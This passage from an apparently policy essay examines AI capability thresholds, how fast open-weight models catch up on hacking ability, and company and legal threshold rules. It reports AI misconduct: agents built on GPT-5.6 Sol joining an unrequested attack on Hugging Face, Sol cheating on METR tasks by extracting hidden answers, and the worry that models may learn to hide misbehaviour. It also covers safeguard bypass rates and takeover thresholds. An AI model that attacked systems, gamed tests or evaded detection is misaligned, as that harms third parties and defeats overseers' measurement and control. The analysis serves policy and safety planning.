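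The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, covered only about a week of activity and could not see all of the agents' communications. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, and one of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in that model's analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an informed impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against.

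The incident shows that a group of agents built on models that still fail at much of AI research can do serious harm that nobody asked for. A planner who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the AI Security Institute's simulation would have placed it safely below a threshold for hacking ability, yet it was among the models that attacked Hugging Face. The simulation and the attack had different targets, and the attack involved a second model, so the comparison is only suggestive. But anyone who plans for a threshold system has to decide whether "system" means one model or all the copies of it that a company runs at once.

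## How capabilities spread after the first system

The threshold system will probably not stay unique for long, whether a planner counts it as one model or as all of that model's copies. Other developers build models with the same ability, some publish them for anyone to download, and the price of using them falls. The diffusion lag is the time between the first system with a capability and wide access to that capability. A planner who knows this lag can roughly estimate how long the first system will matter more than the many that follow it.

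### Five stages of access

Hacking ability is the best-documented example, because government testers have measured it the same way on many models. In 2026 the ability to take over a small, weakly defended company network passed through five stages. The fourth involved open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change.

| Stage | Example from 2026 | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it on 7 April | The developer can secure the model, test it and decide who gets it |
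| Selected users | Mythos Preview from April | Chosen companies can find and repair flaws in their own software |
| General release | Four closed models on public release by the summer | Customers can use the model, and the developer can refuse requests and ban users |
| Open weights | Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 from about the end of August | Anyone can use or alter the model, and defenders have to rely on their own precautions |
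| Cheap, routine use | A DeepSeek model at $2–3 an attempt | Criminals with little money can try many targets, and small firms can test their own security |

A capability can skip stages as it spreads. A thief who copied a model's weights could take the capability out of the developer's control overnight, and a developer can publish weights on the day it announces a model. The move to open weights matters most because nobody can reverse it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers, where the developer can't monitor them or withdraw the model.

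Systems at several of these stages are in use at once. In November 2026 OpenAI offered its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The public could use other OpenAI models with safeguards against hacking, and anyone could download GLM-5.3. A funder deciding which system to prepare for would also have had to specify who would be using it.

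### From the first success to an open model

AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the only model to have finished for just a few weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, and AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished in six of ten attempts,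 so the best performance had improved without a new model.

In July AISI estimated how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. It matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. This gap of 4 to 7 months was narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

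If this gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. That is a simple extrapolation from 7 April, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

The first sign of a match came slightly earlier. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later published them. AISI had tested the model jointly with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over the network in one of ten attempts.

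The difference between one success in ten and three in ten could be luck. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, which is closer to Opus 4.6's average than to Mythos Preview's. In another 41 tasks, which required models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, the most capable models gained full control of the target in about 20, and Kimi K3 never did.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic was assessing a competitor, though, and an outside estimate is more modest. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier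 was six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

Both assessments could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building attacks and weaker at other cyber tasks. An open model has finished the network once, repeating April's headline result, but the evidence that any open model had matched Mythos Preview's overall hacking ability by September is mixed.

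### Each ability has its own lag

AISI warns against drawing inferences from its cyber results about other capabilities. Lags can differ between capabilities even for a single model. CAISI (2026) judged the open model GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but only to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on its overall set of tests. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. A funder worried about biological weapons can't assume that defenders will have 4 to 7 months, because that range doesn't come from biological tests.

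Estimates of the lag in general capability are similar in size but differ on whether it is growing or shrinking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months, so the general gap grew slightly while AISI's cyber gap shrank. AISI had earlier cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind, a gap it said had narrowed over two years. These estimates use different tests and models, so a planner can rely on a lag of several months but not on a trend.

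The lag also depends on how followers catch up. One possible method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at building attacks. A developer that limits access to its best model gives followers less to copy, which could lengthen the lag if they depend heavily on copying but would make little difference if they mostly rely on their own research.

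All these figures start from an announcement or a release. They leave out the time a model spent in internal use, so the full lag from the first system is longer than any of them.

### Why access spreads faster than adoption

Open-weight models can make an ability much cheaper as well as easier to get. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The models in each pair were released four or five months apart. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

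Researchers disagree about how quickly prices fall in general. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. The price of a task depends on the price per token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) and on how many tokens the model uses. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.4, used about 15 times as many tokens as a Google model in one early test. A model with a tenth of another's price per token would cost 50% more per task if it used 15 times as many tokens.

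The comparison also has to account for failure. A full-length attempt on AISI's network costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, but the cheaper model doesn't get as far. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals compared both cost and success on two other simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved 81% of the objectives at $17–46 an attempt, and a DeepSeek model achieved 73% at $2–3. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. An attacker who doesn't mind failing could still prefer the DeepSeek model, because one attempt with the OpenAI model costs as much as at least five with DeepSeek.

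Firms' use of AI has grown much more slowly. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show a rise from about 18% to 22% of US firms in eight months. Both figures come from the same Census Bureau survey question. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI in almost five years, although adoption could speed up. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has reorganised around it.

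Access to a model spreads faster than adoption because one developer can give everyone access by publishing a file. To adopt the model, each organisation has to connect it to its own data, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, train staff and change how they work. A cheaper model does little to shorten those steps. Organisations with many programmers can move quickly. Xataka reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.4, the financial company Revolut already had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

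Slow average adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers can be among the fastest adopters. Criminals can start using a model the day they download it, while a hospital may need months to replace an old computer system that the model can break into. A capability can therefore cause harm well before it delivers most of its economic benefits, and before most defenders have made any changes.

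### When the first system settles matters

Other developers can catch up only if the first system leaves them time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it might not, because its developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, he expects the first project to complete that change before any other begins it. If the change takes many years, several projects will probably be going through it at once, and perhaps none will dominate.

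The argument holds only if a developer can turn its lead into dominance before the lead runs out. With a four-month lead, a developer that needs six weeks could succeed before a rival arrives, but one that needs nine months would face competition before it was halfway through. The developer needs time to improve the system and then to use it, perhaps to build weapons or disable a rival's computers. Some of that work depends on factories and people, so faster thinking alone may not shorten it much.

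If the condition holds, the later spread of the capability hardly matters, and a funder should devote nearly all of the 100 researcher-years to the first system. If the condition fails, the funder has to prepare for a world in which several developers, and later the public, have the same capability.

The lead that matters in this condition is over a company's strongest rival, which usually has a closed model too, so the open-weight lag is the wrong measure. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network within weeks of Mythos Preview, so the lead over the closest rival was much shorter than 4 to 7 months. But we can't tell from the dates of public tests what a company has in internal use, and a developer trying to dominate would have good reason to keep its best system internal. Rivals would then have no outputs to copy unless they stole the system.

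The measured lags become a poorer guide if AI starts to speed up AI research. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader reaches automated AI R&D, and automation triples the speed of research. In the four months the follower takes to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up equally, it stays four months behind, but the capability gap is three times as large. The leader may need less time to achieve dominance with that larger gap, so the same lag could be enough when it wasn't before.

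The lead would grow if research kept accelerating as the leader's systems improved. It would shrink if the leader ran short of computing power or thieves copied its work. METR's estimate that one company's pace had doubled in a year gives some reason to take continued acceleration seriously. The existing lags show only that followers have caught up within months while people still did much of the research. They provide almost no evidence about how long dominance would take, since none of the models tested came close to achieving it, and taking over a small, undefended network is far easier than overpowering a state.

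### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, assumes that capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues against relying on efforts to limit dangerous capabilities to a small number of actors. Because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, the restrictions would have to cover more and more people and become increasingly intrusive. She proposes using the time between the first system and wide access as an "adaptation buffer" to strengthen defences.

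This plan needs work on both the threshold system and the spread that follows. Someone has to watch the frontier closely enough to notice the first system with a dangerous capability, because that is when the buffer begins. Others have to prepare for the weaker and cheaper models that will later gain it, which may be easier to misuse than the first system. A funder could divide the 100 researcher-years between testing frontier models and, for example, helping hospitals replace vulnerable software. The plan fails if the first system achieves dominance, or if defenders need longer than the buffer lasts.

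Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview was close to a deliberate trial of this idea. The company withheld the model from the public and gave early access, through Project Glasswing, to large technology, security and financial companies and to organisations that maintain critical software. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) describes the aim as securing the most important software before similar tools reached more people. By Anthropic's count, the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

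There is some evidence that firms in the programme disclosed more flaws than they would have without it. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compared 13 US firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from that comparison, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The increase was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been improving faster already. The paper also counted disclosed flaws, which the firms had not necessarily repaired.

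The buffer lasted about three and a half to five months, depending on whether Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 marks its end. Finding a flaw takes only part of that time. A firm that takes one month to find a flaw, one to write the repair and three to install it everywhere needs five months in all. A seven-month buffer would leave it two months to spare, but a four-month buffer would leave its customers exposed for a month.

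Repairs can even help attackers. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, describes an Epoch experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 access to code changes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used these changes to identify the newly repaired flaws and build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. The same approach failed on Chrome, even after roughly $100,000 of spending. For software that publishes its repairs before delivering them, the buffer for each newly repaired flaw may be a day or two. Developers can lengthen it only by delivering repairs sooner or publishing them later.

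Developers of open models can themselves give defenders a little extra time by delaying the release of weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights with a new licence condition that very large hosting companies pass a security review. It has promised to publish GLM-5.4's weights only after further security work and has set no date. Xataka suspects a commercial motive as well, because customers have to pay Z.ai in the meantime, but a longer delay still gives defenders more time.

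OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, in stages. It began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while approved defenders can get less restricted models through a programme called Daybreak. Because OpenAI restricted mainly one ability, whereas Anthropic had restricted its whole model, many more people can benefit from the model's other skills. But if attackers learn to get around the refusals, the buffer could end long before an open model catches up.

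AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's better-protected network in every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage this. The typical cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released 11 weeks later. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits to the result, including that no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks and that the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections.

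If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027. AISI also thinks this could happen in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. But AISI published its result only on 1 December, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review their risk assessments and repair known flaws within hours. Almost three months of that lag had passed by then, so an organisation that began preparing that day would have one to four months left.

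## Rules that take effect at a capability threshold

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities almost three months before AISI published its result, because company policy required it. That policy puts threshold focus into practice through threshold rules, which attach duties to a level of ability before any system has reached it. Such rules place little burden on developers of weaker systems and let everyone see in advance what should happen at the threshold. The people writing them also don't yet have a finished product to protect. But a threshold rule works only if someone notices in time that a system has crossed the threshold, and the developer then does what it promised.

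### From a dangerous ability to a duty

A company or government writes a threshold rule by naming a dangerous ability, choosing tests for it, deciding which result counts as crossing the threshold (the trigger), and setting the duties that follow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two triggers for hacking. A model is rated High if, roughly, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have them in place during development.

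OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a score, and people have to judge what "many" and "well-defended" mean.

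In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in hacking, which it did as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. That uncertainty was enough to trigger the level's requirements, so OpenAI tightened network access and the protection of the model's weights, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

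OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

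Before release, OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model acting without permission. In tests of attempts to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into planted targets 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI judged the risk low enough for release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubt.

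Under the framework, OpenAI, which wants to release the model, decides both whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. If each attempt to get round the refusals had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model does).

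One of OpenAI's biggest precautions of the summer was a response to an accident, the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its larger training runs until 28 August. Sol, which took part in the attack, was rated High, not Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack, but the agents were running in an internal test. If a rule's duties mostly begin at release, few of them apply during internal testing.

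### Ability, computing power and company size

Company frameworks mostly base their thresholds on what a system can do in tests. Laws have also used the amount of computing power that went into training and the size of the developer, which officials can check more easily. These two measures are proxies for danger, so rules based on them can miss dangerous systems and catch harmless ones.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it catches | What it misses |
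|---|---|---|---|
| Tested ability (company frameworks) | After testing, if the results are clear | Systems with a listed dangerous ability, whatever their size | Dangers nobody listed, abilities the tests failed to bring out, companies with no framework |
| Training compute (EU AI Act, California's SB 53) | Usually before training | Very large training runs, including harmless ones | Efficient or specialised models that are dangerous |
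| Developer's revenue (Illinois SB 315) | From its accounts | Large companies, even if their systems are weak | Well-funded laboratories with few sales, people who alter open models |

Tests of ability measure danger most directly, but they cover only the dangers someone thought to list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated R&D. Hacking isn't among them. Anthropic's best-known precaution of 2026 was to withhold Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, which was a good decision but not one that the company's threshold table required.

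The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. A developer can calculate these figures in advance, and they stay the same even if the model hides its capabilities.

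A fixed compute line becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the computing power they needed the year before to reach a given ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below both lines. As computers get cheaper, more ordinary models will also exceed 10²⁵. The line would then burden developers of modest products and miss some developers who had caught up using less computing power. A legislature could adjust the line, but lowering it would bring in still more ordinary models.

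Illinois SB 315 bases its threshold on the developer's size, set at $500 million in revenue. This protects small firms and targets those that can afford to comply. But a laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors and build a highly dangerous system without selling anything, which would keep it below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't cover a criminal who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards.

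A law's reach also depends on how it combines its triggers. California reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either threshold. The Commission's power to designate models instead adds a second way for a model to be covered. This alternative trigger catches more of the dangerous systems but makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

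Each of these triggers also applies to a single model or company, so it can miss what many agents do together, as in the Hugging Face attack. Running more copies of a model doesn't change its training compute.

### One model, three time horizons

Testers may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, even for a listed ability. METR's time horizon is a common measure of how much work an AI can do alone. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

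METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
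| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A rule triggered at 40 hours, a normal working week, would not apply to Sol under METR's usual method but would apply under either of the others. Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also be able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts removes most of the evidence from the longest tasks, which matter most here. Counting cheating as success rewards a skill the test wasn't meant to measure, although finding ways round restrictions is itself a dangerous ability.

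METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI R&D. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but Anthropic (2026) says the results remain ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and responded by adding safeguards without waiting for proof.

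Rule-makers can also leave a margin by setting the trigger below the level they fear. The margin has to cover progress between tests and abilities the tests miss. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because, according to the change log in its current policy, the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. To give testers time for better work, the 2024 version also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, which requires a larger margin.

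### The threshold for automated AI research

Band B depends on the threshold for automated AI R&D, which Anthropic has redefined repeatedly. In early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic changed the definition again in April and July.

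Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. If the inputs to AI normally multiply capability-relevant compute by nine in a year, they would have to multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

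The July revision also says that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic reasons that if a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace and AI doubled it again, the trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion makes sense for a rule aimed at runaway progress, but a company could become very dependent on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

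Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed on whether the threshold has been reached. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure either condition in the policy. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace. According to thezvi, the card estimates an increase of at least 1.5 times.

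METR reached a higher figure in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the trigger of 2. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", according to thezvi.

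Whether a company has passed the threshold also depends on what people measure. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that estimate were right and productivity translated directly into progress, the company would be far past the threshold. The measured pace of progress suggests that staff overestimate the gain or that much of it is lost, perhaps while researchers wait for experiments.

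Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on people who have seen the data and still disagree. McCandlish promised a separate analysis of where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

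### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best evidence on whether a developer will keep to a burdensome threshold rule comes from Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. If a model reached the next threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026.

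Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a crossing did less than it had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, at higher levels of capability, one company might be unable to put the safeguards in place alone. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

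The new policy adds a collective action argument. If one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer loses influence and the ability to study the best models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give another justification based on testing. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very costly pause. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed nearcasting, led the development of the new version.

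A company can follow that incentive without being dishonest. Suppose the required safeguards cost $12 billion, and testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. Declaring a crossing means spending that money now, while another test costs almost nothing, so a company under commercial pressure will tend to keep testing. If the rule had instead required $3 billion of safeguards at each of four successive levels, the company would already have spent $9 billion by the time it was testing for the fourth. Delaying would then save only $3 billion, and most of the protection would already be in place.

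Anthropic's record fits this reasoning. In May 2025, before it was sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold, it adopted the safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3, which include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better safeguards and that the burden was reasonable. It kept those protections in version 3.0 of the policy but dropped the pledge for later levels, where compliance might have meant stopping work for years.

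This doesn't prove that a burdensome rule always fails, because the pledge was never as firm as many people believed. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors had passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund thought the company was unlikely to pause anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also warn that other companies may weaken their policies without adding anything in return. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers considered the change a broken commitment.

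Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a model past the automated R&D threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. Neither commitment applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which may be the most dangerous situation, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

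The change matters more because Anthropic dropped the pledge, the most expensive part of the rule, shortly before it might have been needed. Nine months later, METR estimated a pace close to the level at which the old policy would have required much stronger protection. METR and the old policy used different baselines, so the old trigger might not quite have applied.

In its place, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic could do this useful work without waiting for a threshold, but it chose the goal and judged the result itself.

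### Duties for successive levels

One alternative is to plan different measures for each capability level. *Four Phases of AGI* divides AI into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems. It links below-human systems mainly to bias, false information and misuse, and human-level systems to job losses, dependence on AI and concentration of power. Moderately superhuman systems might escape human control, but people would still have a chance of defeating them. The paper classes a system as superintelligent once people would have no chance of defeating it.

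The essay predicts that the boundaries between levels will be blurry and that some levels will last much longer than others. If human-level AI lasted only a year and a law took two years to pass, a government that waited for human-level AI before starting on a law would finish after more capable systems had arrived. The essay therefore recommends preparing now for moderately superhuman systems, since it may already be too late to design ideal rules for the levels below. A funder who agreed would move some of the 100 researcher-years from band A to bands B and C.

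This approach also contains a strict threshold. The essay proposes that developers stay below the level at which a misaligned system would probably defeat humanity, while researchers raise that level by improving safety methods and defences. According to the essay, people don't yet know how to measure general intelligence beyond the human range or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Planning for four levels makes measurement harder, because testers have to find three boundaries rather than one. But each mistake is less serious if the duties increase gradually and many of them are already in force.

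Other duties apply without any test of a model's abilities. On 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait applies to each new frontier model, so nobody has to prove that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The company must still decide which models count as frontier models, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

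Incident reporting is probably the easiest duty to extend to every capability level, because a developer can report what went wrong even if nobody had predicted that its model could do it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so California could miss an early warning from a smaller model.

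Incident reports can also miss misbehaviour that models hide. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents from its internal use. But it said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Auditors need access to training and internal systems to tell whether a fall in reported incidents means that models are safer or that they are better at hiding misbehaviour. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that auditors may not be able to publish what they find.

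The main argument for thresholds is that thorough audits are expensive. If an audit costs $2 million a year and there are 200 developers, auditing all of them costs $400 million, while auditing the five with the strongest models costs $10 million. Auditing everyone might also lead small developers to quit, and auditors would spend most of their time on systems that can't do much harm. A short incident form costs far less, so it makes sense to require it from everyone and reserve audits for developers whose models exceed a high compute threshold or have worrying test results.

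The most expensive duties, such as security against state attackers, still need a trigger. Rule-makers can reduce the risk that it comes too late by requiring the slowest preparations at lower capability levels and by acting on reasonable doubt, as OpenAI did in August. They can also let a serious incident trigger the same duties as a test result. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to tighten controls on its internal agents after the July attack on Hugging Face, even though Sol had not reached the Critical level.

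## How timeline forecasts change the plan

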